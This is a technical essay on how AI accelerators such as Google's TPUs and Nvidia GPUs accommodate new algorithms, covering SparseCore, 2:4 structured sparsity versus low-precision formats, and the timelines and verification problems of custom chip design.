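| Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
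| Convolutional networks, mostly for images | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | none | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns mix training with inference, so the differences between them are only approximate, but the direction of change is clear. In 2026, transformers made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs, and recurrent networks made up less than 0.5%. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, had overtaken convolutional networks.

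Jouppi and colleagues report that transformers reached 21% of the workload 15 months after their publication, which they date to December 2017. Even if built as quickly as the first TPU, a chip designed for transformers after their publication would only just have reached Google's data centres by then, too late to be running a fifth of the workload. Google ran transformers on chips it already had or was about to deploy, so any hardware penalty they faced did not stop them spreading.

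The penalty for training a transformer on TPU v4, rather than on a chip made purely for transformers, was probably small. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, trained for 50 days on TPU v4 at 57.8% of peak speed, so perfect utilisation would have made training only 1.7 times faster. A chip made purely for transformers might also have fitted in more arithmetic for the same money, so the penalty could have been more than 1.7-fold, but that figure is far below the 60-fold penalty in the earlier sparse example.

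Recurrent networks were 29% of TPU inference in early 2020, and a designer could reasonably have built special circuits for them. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such circuits would have been of little use once recurrent networks became less popular. TPU v4 instead gained 128 megabytes of shared on-chip memory, which any program could use. This memory doubled the speed of one recurrent model and made Google's main applications 1.2 times faster on average.

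Existing accelerators had more trouble with the size of large language models than with the algorithm itself. Google left its large language models out of its comparison of TPU v3 with TPU v4, partly because TPU v3's fixed two-dimensional network made it difficult to divide such models efficiently among chips. TPU v4 had a three-dimensional network that optical switches could rearrange. The benefit to language models was partly luck, because Google began designing TPU v4 two years before the publication of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set off the enthusiasm for large language models, and chose the switches for reliability and size.

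### SparseCore

Recommendation models, which Google uses for advertising, search ranking and YouTube, start from facts such as which words are in a query. A model looks up each fact in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding. A table of English words might have 80,000 rows of 100 numbers each. One example needs only a few rows, which the model usually adds together, but they can be anywhere in the table. A model's tables can total several terabytes, so Google splits them across the memory of many chips.

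The matrix units are of little use for embedding look-ups, because each look-up reads a small amount of data and does almost no arithmetic with it, and the chips have to exchange lists of varying length. Google could have kept the embedding tables in the memory of the CPUs that manage the TPUs, but in TPU v4 one CPU computer serves four TPUs, and its memory would have slowed all four.

Google's SparseCore, a processor for embeddings, has 16 small compute tiles. Each tile has its own channel to high-bandwidth memory and can have several requests in progress at once. In each tile, one part fetches embedding rows, a small programmable vector unit combines them, and another part writes updated values back during training. Units shared between the tiles handle specific embedding operations. The SparseCores use about 5% of the chip's area and power and run at the same time as the TensorCores.

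In a test with 128 TPU v4 chips, one of Google's recommendation models ran five to seven times slower with its tables in CPU memory than with SparseCores. This is a fairly direct measurement of a hardware penalty that a small amount of silicon can remove. The test did not cover running the look-ups on the TensorCores, which Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues say would also be inefficient, though they give no figure.

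Google built SparseCore for work it already had, not as a guess about future algorithms. Simple layered networks and recommendation models made up 61% of TPU work in 2016, and SparseCore was already in TPU v2, although Google did not disclose it until 2023. Because its tiles are programmable, Google could adapt it as transformers spread, using it to combine partial results from many chips, pick out the largest values in a list, and do some of the small irregular steps in generating text. A fixed table-lookup circuit might have gone largely unused on chips that mostly run language models.

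Google's newest chips, the two eighth-generation TPUs it announced in April 2026, are more specialised (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). TPU 8t, for training, keeps the SparseCores and adds an engine for language models. TPU 8i, for inference, replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with a unit that only combines results from different cores, which makes those operations five times faster on the chip. It also has three times as much on-chip memory, and a network in which data needs at most seven hops between chips instead of 16. Google says TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood on large language models that must respond quickly. That figure includes every improvement between the two generations, so the share that comes from specialisation is unknown. Still, it suggests that the older design was not ideal for serving transformers, more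 than eight years after their invention.

In November 2026 Google announced two more systems, bringing the total to four in one year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). They look like variants rather than new architectures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* describes the 8i Max as two chips on one package, and the 8tx as a system with a different make of CPU. Google listed all four as "coming soon" that month, and Ironwood was the newest TPU on general sale. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, told Pariseau (*New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*) that other workloads might need their own chips.

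### What the TPU record leaves out

Transformers were easy for existing accelerators to absorb because they spend nearly all their time on dense matrix multiplication, which TPUs were built for. They suit a TPU better than the recurrent networks they replaced because they process the whole input at once, while a recurrent network has to process a sequence in order. The switch was a large change for researchers, but it moved work towards the part of the chip with the most arithmetic capacity. It is therefore weak evidence of how well existing accelerators would run an algorithm that moves work away from that part.

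The record also has a selection problem. Google does over 90% of its training on TPUs, so an idea that ran at 1% of a TPU's peak speed would probably have looked poor in early tests and never become a large share of the workload. The table of model types therefore shows only the algorithms that TPUs absorbed, not the ones that researchers gave up because TPUs ran them badly. Jouppi and colleagues are also describing their own product, and they take other accelerators' similar features as a sign that the design was right. The similarity could equally mean that most of the industry has made the same bet on dense arithmetic.

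Stability has meanwhile made the chips less suitable for some programs. Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, Google's newest widely available chip, peak speed rose 50-fold but memory bandwidth only about 10-fold. If two algorithms ran equally fast on TPU v2 in 2017, one that keeps the matrix units busy could now run up to five times faster on Ironwood than one that spends its time waiting for memory.

Graphcore chose a different design, with 1,472 small cores and 900 megabytes of on-chip memory per chip but no high-bandwidth memory. In published benchmarks, TPU v4 was 4.3 to 4.5 times faster than a Graphcore system of the same size on a language model and an image classifier, although the TPU's peak speed was only 10% higher. Yet Graphcore's chips beat a GPU in the simulation of brain cortex described earlier. Google's design would have been the better choice for the last decade of mainstream AI,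 but these results don't show which would be better for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

### Which new algorithms fall on each side

The vector unit allows a TPU to run almost any algorithm, but not necessarily at a useful speed. In TPU v4, each TensorCore has 2,048 vector arithmetic units, while its matrix units perform 131,072 operations per cycle. If each vector unit performs one operation per cycle, together they reach 1/64 of the matrix speed, or about 1.6%. The two kinds of unit can work at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

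time = max(1 − f, 64f)

Here f is the share of operations that only the vector units can do, and a time of 1 means that every operation runs at full matrix speed. With f at 1%, the vector work finishes first and adds no time. The break-even point is about 1.5%. At 10% the program takes 6.4 times as long, and at 50% it takes 32 times as long. Real programs overlap their work less neatly, and these figures, like the earlier 60-fold one, are upper estimates of the hardware penalty. Still, the calculation shows that raising f by a few percentage points can make an algorithm that ran at full speed several times slower.

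| Change in the algorithm | Likely result on existing accelerators |
|---|---|
| Dense layers in a new arrangement, such as diffusion models | Runs well once the compiler and kernels catch up |
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of weights for each token | Arithmetic runs well; traffic between chips may limit the speed |
| New activation or normalisation function | Little loss if it is a small share of the work |
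| Numbers with fewer bits | Runs now in a wider format; the full gain needs a chip with the new format |
| Large look-up tables | Runs well with SparseCores or similar units, several times slower without |
| Unstructured sparsity in weights or activations | Loses most of the saving in arithmetic |
| Long chains of dependent steps, or learning from one example at a time | Leaves most of the chip idle |

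How well existing chips absorb the changes in the middle rows depends on circumstances. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025), a Google paper, lists mixture-of-experts layers among those that TensorCores accelerate, because each block is dense. However, these layers may require any chip to send data to any other, and the TPU 8i's new network is partly a response to that. Google sometimes trains a model in a low-precision format that only its next chip will support, so that the model is ready when the chip arrives.

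The last row has a physical cause that programming can't remove. Dean estimates that moving a weight across a chip can take about 1,000 picojoules, while multiplying by it takes about one. With a batch of 256 inputs, the energy used to move the weight falls to about 4 picojoules per multiplication. With a batch of one, moving data uses nearly all the energy.

Changing the algorithm can sometimes get around this. In speculative decoding, a system guesses the next eight tokens, checks them all together, and keeps perhaps five or six. Each weight the chip moves then contributes to several tokens of the answer instead of one. This works because the system can check tokens in parallel, even though writing text is sequential. An algorithm whose steps each need the exact result of the previous one can't be sped up this way, and neither a better compiler nor a larger matrix unit would help it much.

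## Adding a feature to the next GPU: structured sparsity at Nvidia

If rewriting software doesn't make an algorithm fast enough, a GPU maker can build support for it into its next model. The algorithm's inventors then don't have to pay for a custom chip, and every buyer of the GPU gets the feature. Nvidia did this for sparsity, and since 2020 its data-centre GPUs have been able to skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern of two in every four values, written 2:4. The circuits worked, but few developers used them. Over the same years Nvidia added number formats with fewer bits, and these became standard.

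### How two-in-four sparsity works

The 2:4 format requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights along a row of the matrix. Trained networks rarely meet this requirement, so a developer first prunes the network by replacing the two weights nearest to zero in each group with zeros. The table shows two groups from one row, with invented numbers.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
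| Original weights | 0.9, −0.8, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.1, 0, −0.3, 0.2 |
| Weights after pruning | 0.9, −0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.3, 0.2 |
| Values stored | 0.9, −0.8 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| Positions stored, 2 bits each | 00, 01 | 10, 11 |
| Inputs to the row | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Inputs selected | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Sum of products | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The pruned row gives 1.1, while the original gives 1.9. Part of this error comes from the fixed pattern, which removes a weight of 0.6 from group 1 but keeps two smaller weights in group 2. Developers retrain the remaining weights to correct such errors.

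In the tensor core, a selector circuit reads the stored positions and picks out the matching inputs, so the multipliers skip the dropped weights. Pool's talk *Accelerating Sparsity in the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* (2020) uses the example of a tile of 16 by 32 weights. A dense tensor core handles 16 columns at a time and needs two steps for this tile. After compression the tile is 16 by 16, and the core finishes it in one step.

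The speedup can't exceed twofold, because the chip has the same multipliers as before and always stores two values per group. If three weights in a group are zero, the chip still stores one of the zeros and multiplies by it. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can use the format.

The position bits reduce the saving in memory. Four 16-bit weights take 64 bits, while the compressed group takes 36 (32 for two weights and 4 for their positions), a saving of 44%. For 8-bit weights, the group shrinks from 32 bits to 20, a saving of 37.5%. In general, the saving is 1/2 − 1/b, where b is the number of bits per weight, so it falls to 25% for 4-bit weights. Nvidia (2020) advertised an almost twofold reduction in storage and memory traffic, but the actual reduction is 1.8-fold for 16-bit weights and 1.6-fold for 8-bit ones.

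### From the pruning papers to the A100

Nikko Ström published a paper on pruning, the removal of connections from a neural network, in 1997. In 2015 Song Han, Jeff Pool, John Tran and William Dally showed that pruning could cut the number of weights in a network nearly 13-fold without reducing its accuracy. Nvidia launched the A100, the first GPU with sparse tensor cores, in May 2020, and Pool, by then a senior architect at Nvidia, presented the feature. The A100 came 23 years after Ström's paper and five years after the 2015 one. Five years is the more useful figure, since there was little demand for fast neural networks in 1997.

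The 2015 method left zeros anywhere in the matrix. GPUs handle such unstructured sparsity badly, so Nvidia did not build that method into its hardware. Researchers published several papers on more regular patterns between 2017 and 2019. Nvidia must have chosen its own pattern during those years or earlier, given how long a GPU takes to design.

With half the weights set to zero, the fixed pattern reduced accuracy only slightly. Pool compared several ways of halving BERT-Large, a language model from Google. The 2:4 version came close to the original, as did a version with half of its weights removed in no particular pattern. A network with half the width was much worse, and so was one that lost whole blocks of 32 by 32 weights. The fixed pattern's main drawback was its limited speedup at higher levels of sparsity. A network in which nine weights in ten are zero needs a tenth of the arithmetic,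 but a sparse tensor core saves at most half. A chip that could skip every zero without overhead would be five times as fast.

Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture about every two years: Ampere (the A100's architecture) in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Rubin's debut in January, but in July the cloud company CoreWeave was still testing a pre-production rack. A feature that misses one architecture normally waits two years for the next, plus the time until customers install it.

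### Nvidia's accuracy tests

Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, tested a simple recipe:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Set the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero.
3. Repeat the training with the same settings, starting from the surviving weights and keeping the zeros in place.

| Task | Network | Dense, 16-bit | 2:4, 16-bit | 2:4, 8-bit |
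|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (% correct) | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Detecting objects (average precision) | Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |
| Translating English to German (BLEU score) | GNMT | 24.6 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Answering questions (F1 score) | BERT-Large | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.8 |

Converting the dense BERT-Large to 8-bit numbers lowered its score to 90.9, so almost none of the drop in the last column comes from sparsity. Pool reported that, for all 34 networks Nvidia had tested by May 2020, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs.

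The 2021 paper reports some exceptions. Compact networks lost accuracy at first. MobileNet v2, an image classifier for phones, fell from 71.6% to 69.6%, but recovered when the researchers rearranged the columns of its matrices before pruning to spread large weights across groups. A few image generators got worse. For BERT-Large, the question-answering dataset was too small to restore accuracy, so the team had to repeat the much longer first phase of training.

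Mishra and colleagues chose to repeat the whole training because it worked for every type of network without adjustment. They shortened it for some networks (from 90 passes through the data to 15 for ResNet-50), but found no short recipe that worked for all of them. They also left open how pruning would affect models trained to the limit of their capacity, which is closer to how today's large language models are trained.

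### Measured speedups

On the A100, Pool measured speedups of 1.44 to 1.78 on single matrix multiplications of the sizes that BERT-Large uses. The whole model ran only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster, because softmax, normalisation and the multiplications inside attention, which involve no weights, stayed dense. Making the sparse multiplications 1.8 times faster made the network 1.5 times faster, which implies that they took about three quarters of the original running time. Even the full twofold speedup on them would have made the model only 1.6 times faster.

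*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) contains the most thorough measurements for recent language models. One test used vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, on a single H100. It compared Meta's dense Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to Sparse Llama, a pruned and retrained version of it. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Version | Weights in memory (GiB) | Prefill (thousand tokens per second) | Decode, 64 requests at once (tokens per second) | Maths problems solved |
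|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 | 41.4 | 6,424 | 59.6% |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 9.3 | 40.7 | 6,477 | 62.4% |
| Dense, FP8 | 8.5 | 58.9 | 8,556 | 56.8% |
| 2:4, FP8 | 6.1 | 74.6 | 9,914 | 61.2% |

With 16-bit numbers, 2:4 sparsity brought no speedup. Qin attributes this to vLLM's kernels, since Nvidia's own library was faster on the same chip. When added to FP8, sparsity raised prefill speed by 27% and decode speed by 16%. The differences in maths scores are too small to be meaningful. *2:4 Sparse Llama FP8* (Red Hat, 2024) had reported similar gains from sparsity alone, averaging 20% in throughput. Red Hat's engineers wrote the sparse kernels for vLLM.

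Nvidia advertised much higher speeds. Its headline figure for the H100 was 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is twice the dense peak because it assumes 2:4 sparsity. SemiAnalysis has criticised this practice, arguing that no one uses the feature.

### Why few developers used it

Retraining was the largest obstacle. Retraining an image classifier is affordable, but few companies would train a large language model twice to save a fifth of its serving cost. Skipping the retraining makes the model much less accurate. According to *SlideSparse* (2026), pruning half of the weights in Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, cut its accuracy on reasoning problems from 54% to 15%.

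The makers of Sparse Llama showed that a shorter retraining run can work. It used 13 billion tokens, far fewer than the original training, and Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *2:4 Sparse Llama*, report that the model recovered 98% of the original's score on a standard set of benchmarks. Qin tried an even shorter run, with these results for Llama 3.1 8B in FP8:

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Maths problems solved |
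|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| Pruned, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse Llama) | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models have almost the same perplexity, but the one retrained longer solves twice as many problems. It was also retrained on different data, so the longer retraining may not explain the whole difference. A developer who checked only perplexity, the usual test for sparse models, would stop retraining too early and ship a model that reasons badly.

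Training gained even less than inference. Training also involves multiplying by the transposed weight matrix, in which rows become columns, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros then run in the wrong direction for the tensor core. If every row of a matrix keeps its first weight, for example, the first column contains no zeros. Developers can enforce the pattern in both directions, but this further restricts which weights they can keep. The positions of the zeros also have to change as the weights do, and each change can disturb training.

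Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta found a way around some of these problems only in 2026, in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*. They measured a speedup of 1.4 to 1.5 on single multiplications, but estimated that using 2:4 sparsity throughout the feedforward blocks of a model with 405 billion weights would speed up training only 1.2-fold. They then combined 2:4 sparsity with sparse activations and finished with ordinary dense training, which they estimate made training a 1-billion-weight model 1.35 times faster with no loss of quality. For a 7-billion-weight model they give 1.39, which is hard to reconcile with their recipe. Only 10,000 of the 48,000 training steps were sparse, so even if those steps had taken no time, training would have been only 1.26 times faster than with 48,000 dense steps.

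Nvidia provided a software library and a pruning tool from the start, but vLLM gained fast sparse FP8 kernels only in December 2024, four and a half years after the A100's launch. Its maintainers removed 2:4 support in January and March 2026 because few users relied on it. The cloud company HPC-AI warned that the sparse FP8 kernels could fail in some versions of SGLang, another serving program.

*SlideSparse* has since extended the hardware's use to a milder pattern, in which only two weights in eight are zero, by splitting each group of eight into three overlapping windows of four. Each window holds two of the six remaining weights, so the tensor core does three quarters of the dense work. The measured speedup on a 7-billion-weight model approached the theoretical 1.33 times, and the split itself does not reduce accuracy.

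### Competition from low-precision numbers

On the same GPUs, developers could double peak speed more easily by storing each number in fewer bits. The A100 brought Nvidia's GPUs both 2:4 sparsity and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as standard 32-bit numbers with less precision. Hopper added FP8, and Blackwell added NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 16 values share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each weight takes 4.5 bits on average.

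| Architecture | Year | New number format | Sparsity support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 2020 | bfloat16 | 2:4 on weights, 16-bit and 8-bit |
| Hopper | 2022 | FP8 | 2:4 extended to FP8 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | NVFP4 | 2:4 for FP8; pairs of weights for NVFP4 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | none | Dense 4-bit speed up by half, sparse speed unchanged |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3-bit weights, read from a small table | 2:4 on activations, chosen as the model runs |

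Qin compared the two options at equal cost in memory. Because the positions take one bit per original weight, 2:4 sparsity with 8-bit values costs as much as storing every weight in 5 bits. On random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, before any retraining, the errors were:

| Bits per weight (approximate) | 2:4 sparsity | Error | All weights kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 16-bit values | 36.4% | 8-bit | 0.6% |
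| 5 | 8-bit values | 36.4% | 5-bit | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6-bit values | 36.4% | 4-bit | 11.7% |
| 3 | 4-bit values | 37.3% | 3-bit | 27.4% |

Rounding error roughly halves with each added bit. The error from pruning hardly changes, because extra precision in the remaining weights can't restore the dropped ones. In tests on two real language models, low precision did better than pruning at every memory budget, although the gap nearly closed at about 3 bits. Low precision was also faster. On three GPUs, 2:4 sparsity with 16-bit values reached only 74% to 89% of the speed of dense FP8, although in theory both double the speed.

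Sparsity is therefore worth using only after a developer has moved to the lowest precision the GPU supports. In Qin's tests, it then made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times faster. But Nvidia lowered the minimum precision with Hopper and again with Blackwell, so developers had another reduction in precision to make before using sparsity.

Blackwell also changed the sparsity pattern for its 4-bit format, keeping two pairs of adjacent weights in every eight instead of any two weights in every four. The new pattern ran 1.4 times faster than dense NVFP4, but pruning Llama 3.1 8B this way without retraining raised its perplexity from 7 to 109, compared with 22 under the old pattern. Converting Sparse Llama to the new pattern discarded a third of its remaining weights and made it useless, so work done for one generation did not carry over to the next.

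Low precision can also reduce accuracy. FP8 barely changed Llama's perplexity in Qin's tests, but NVFP4 reduced the share of maths problems it solved from 60% to 46%. Adoption also took time. Red Hat's *vLLM brings FP8 inference to the open source community* (2024) announced FP8 support in July 2024, about two years after Nvidia introduced Hopper, and reported that it cut latency by up to half.

The speeds of later chips show how much Nvidia relied on these formats. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Rubin performs 4,000 trillion according to Tom's Hardware, about 13 times as many, and 35,000 trillion in NVFP4, 112 times the A100's figure.

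### What separates the two features

Once a small group of kernel writers has added support for a number format, almost any existing model can use it. With 2:4 sparsity, developers had to retrain and retest each new model for a gain of perhaps a quarter. Number formats also apply to both matrices in a multiplication and reduce memory traffic for activations as well as weights, so they speed up more of the program. Google's SparseCore had a different advantage, because the company already ran large recommendation models that needed it.

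Makers of mass-market GPUs can also reduce support for a feature that customers ignore. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes how programmers' lack of interest in structured sparsity affected later designs. Blackwell Ultra's designers focused on dense 4-bit arithmetic. AMD, whose MI300 chips have similar sparse units, dropped sparsity for low-precision formats in its MI355X to save silicon area.

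Rubin is Nvidia's second attempt, and it removes the need to retrain. Nvidia's description of the Rubin GPU applies the pattern to attention as follows:

1. The GPU calculates the attention scores, QKᵀ, in full.
2. The hardware keeps two scores in each group of four and records their positions as it reads them from the tensor core's memory.
3. Softmax processes only the remaining scores.
4. The tensor core multiplies the result by V, skipping the missing entries.

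Meta researchers had already used 2:4 sparsity on activations with older GPUs. In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025), they trained models whose activations were over 90% zero, so forcing the pattern on them dropped only about 1% of the nonzero values. Qin found that on earlier GPUs, pruning and compressing the attention scores took so long that 16-bit sparse attention ran at about half the speed of the dense version. Rubin does that compression in hardware.

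The feature's effect on accuracy is less clear. In February Chu and colleagues expected Rubin to skip only values that were already zero, automatically and without any loss. According to ServeTheHome's later article *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), users have to switch the feature on, and it skips values close to zero, which is riskier. At Hot Chips in August, Nvidia presented benchmark results in which a sparse model scored close to the dense one, and said that most models need no changes. In Qin's simulations, keeping the top two of every four attention scores sometimes improved retrieval of facts from long texts but never significantly improved mathematical reasoning compared with low-precision numbers.

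The promised gain is also smaller than before. Nvidia's peak figure for Rubin with sparsity is 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 1.4 times the dense figure. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) noted in July that CoreWeave's first benchmarks did not appear to use sparsity and that no tuned kernels for it existed yet. Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, which gives engineers more time to tune kernels for sparsity. Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, will add instructions that avoid loading values the chip will skip. It will also require engineers to rewrite many of their kernels, as Blackwell did after Hopper, so sparse kernels written for Rubin may run on only one generation of GPUs.

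## From first design to first working chip

If neither better kernels nor the next GPU removes enough of the hardware penalty, a company can build its own chip. This usually takes two to three years, much of it spent getting from a first design to a working chip. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala write in *The EDA Primer* (2026) that a three-month delay now costs billions of dollars. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to turn a design into something a factory can make.

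### Architecture and detailed design

The architecture stage starts from a workload, meaning the programs the chip will run, and from targets for speed, power, cost and delivery date. *AI Chips* (Desai, Knowlton and Vishwakarma, 2025) describes how engineers use benchmarks and sample data to find out how much arithmetic, memory bandwidth and communication a workload needs. They then simulate several possible chips, such as a grid of identical cores or a mixture of CPUs, GPUs and custom units. Companies increasingly use AI to explore these options. The stage ends with a plan that gives each design team a fixed area of the chip.

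A new algorithm makes this stage harder because there is no settled workload to measure. Researchers may have tried the algorithm only on small models, and the balance between arithmetic and memory could change as they scale it up. If they change the algorithm after the architects have divided up the chip, the architects have to redo part of the plan or accept a chip suited to an older version.

In detailed design, engineers usually write only 20–30% of the RTL, the description of the chip's behaviour, from scratch. The rest comes from the company's earlier chips or from suppliers, who sell finished blocks such as memory controllers and standard connections. Buying a block saves the company from hiring a team to design it and prove that it meets the industry standard. A start-up has no earlier chips to reuse, so it has to buy more blocks, and its schedule depends on whether suppliers have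 them ready for the chosen manufacturing process. Fitting a bought block into the design can also take longer than expected.

Companies seldom publish the length of these stages separately. Two fast projects went from initial design to tape-out in nine months (OpenAI's Jalapeño) and less than a year (Google's first TPU). If an ordinary project takes two to three years in total, and making and testing the chips takes about half a year, design takes one and a half to two and a half years.

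### Why verification takes so long

Verification starts as soon as there is some RTL to test and continues until the company freezes the design. A fault in a finished chip usually can't be patched the way a fault in a program can.

Engineers can't test a chip design on every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. Circuits with memory are even harder to test fully, since their output also depends on what happened earlier. So engineers write rules for which inputs are legal, and software generates millions of random inputs within those rules and compares the results with a reference model. For small, critical parts such as control logic, engineers can use mathematical tools to prove that a fault is impossible. These tools can't handle wide arithmetic circuits, which are common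 in AI chips.

Engineers also measure coverage, or how much of the design their tests have exercised. Wong and colleagues say that about 90% of the test cases finish quickly, but the remaining 10% can take weeks of work on specially written tests. Any change after the design freeze needs a formal procedure and another round of checks.

Simulating a chip is slow. A finished chip running at a billion cycles per second gets through a trillion cycles in about 17 minutes. Emulators, which copy the design onto large arrays of FPGAs, run at about 50 million cycles per second and would take five and a half hours. Ordinary software simulation is about 1,000 times slower than emulation and would take about 230 days. In April, Siemens (2026) reported that Nvidia had run trillions of cycles in days on Siemens's FPGA equipment before it had any silicon. Emulators also let programmers write and test the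 chip's basic software months before the first chip arrives.

A design can fail even when each of its parts passes its tests. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes many of the hardest faults to interactions between hardware, basic software, power management and real workloads. Different teams often check these areas separately, so one team's wrong assumption about another's work may go unnoticed until bring-up.

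Estimates of verification's share of a chip project vary with what people count. Siemens's 2026 survey puts it at about half of project time, while Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total effort. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens's design-software business, argues in the company's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that 60–70% of engineering effort should go to verification.

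### How often the first chip works

The latest figures come from the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group. Of its 604 participants, 320 worked on ordinary integrated circuits and custom chips and 284 on FPGA projects. People working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators made up an especially large part of the sample.

Foster reports in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of the chip designers surveyed said their first silicon was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at around 30%. It also reports that 75% of projects ran late in the 2024 survey, up from about two thirds in earlier surveys.

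The long-run decline is less certain than it appears because Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, which makes comparisons with older surveys unreliable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but 5% of 320 people is 16, and the sample may contain more difficult chips than before. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Still, the fall from 14% to 5% is too large to be sampling error alone. Foster doesn't claim to know its cause.

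Some of the 95% of first chips that aren't counted as successes are still useful, as Jalapeño's first stepping showed. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four extra versions. Estimates of how long a new chip will take should therefore allow for at least one extra version.

Schirrmeister also said that 70% of these repeats come from design errors due to changes in the specification. This is a particular risk for a chip built around a new algorithm, because the researchers are likely to keep changing the algorithm. Foster says the fall in first-time success is worst among companies that used to buy their chips and are new to designing them, including large cloud companies, because they underestimate verification and lack experience of which faults are likely. He gives no separate success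 rate for them.

### Layout and masks

During layout, software translates the RTL into logic gates, chosen from a library of ready-made designs supplied by the factory or another company. It then places the gates on the chip and connects them with wires. Every signal has to arrive in time for the next clock tick, which means within 0.2 billionths of a second on a chip running at 5 billion cycles per second. Engineers check that the chip will work if the transistors come out slightly slow, the voltage drops or the chip heats up. They also check that the layout follows the factory's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages for advanced processes.

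Layout falls behind schedule when a problem can't be solved by moving gates and wires. The engineers then have to change the RTL, check it again and repeat part of the layout, which can take many weeks. Design software now runs more of these steps together to catch such problems early.

Using a new manufacturing process adds delays. The factory describes each process to its customers in a design kit, and most customers start from an incomplete version while the factory keeps tightening the rules as it learns from test chips. Early customers of Intel's 18A process had version 0.3 of the kit by September 2022, but Intel did not release the final version until July 2024, and its own first 18A processors launched in January 2026. A company that picks an older process gets a finished kit and a library that others have already used.

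After tape-out, a mask shop makes the masks. Each mask is a master pattern for one layer of the chip, and the factory shines light through it to print that pattern on the wafer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from before factories began using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) in production, cites a survey of mask makers in which a mask took an average of about 7 days at 28 nanometres, 13 at 16 to 20 nanometres and 9 at 14 nanometres. The main delay was writing the pattern with an electron beam, which took up to 30 hours per mask on older machines and about 10 on newer ones. A shop can work on many masks at once, and the factory can start on the lower layers before the last masks arrive.

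A set of masks for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Foster. This is one reason companies spend so long verifying a design before ordering the masks.

### Time in the factory

The factory builds the circuits one layer at a time, and an advanced chip passes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more. The time this takes is roughly:

time in factory = number of mask layers × days per layer

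Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take about 0.8. Combining those figures with the number of layers gives:

| Process | Mask layers | Best factories | Average factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40 to 50 | 32 to 40 days | 40 to 75 days |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 48 days | 60 to 90 days |
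| 7 nm, without EUV | 80 to 85 | 64 to 68 days | 80 to 128 days |
| 5 nm, without EUV | about 100 | 80 days | 100 to 150 days |

A 5-nanometre chip would take about twice as long to make as a 28-nanometre one. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography reduces the difference because some patterns that need several passes on older machines can be printed in one. A manager at ASML, which makes EUV machines, expected the machines to save at least a month at 7 nanometres. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says AI processors typically have more layers than simple chips such as microcontrollers.

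The estimates agree fairly well with current practice. Wong and colleagues say wafers take three to four months to make, which would fit 100 layers at 0.9 to 1.2 days each. They give only 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the arrival of first silicon, but both figures can be right if the first few wafers move through the factory faster than ordinary production wafers.

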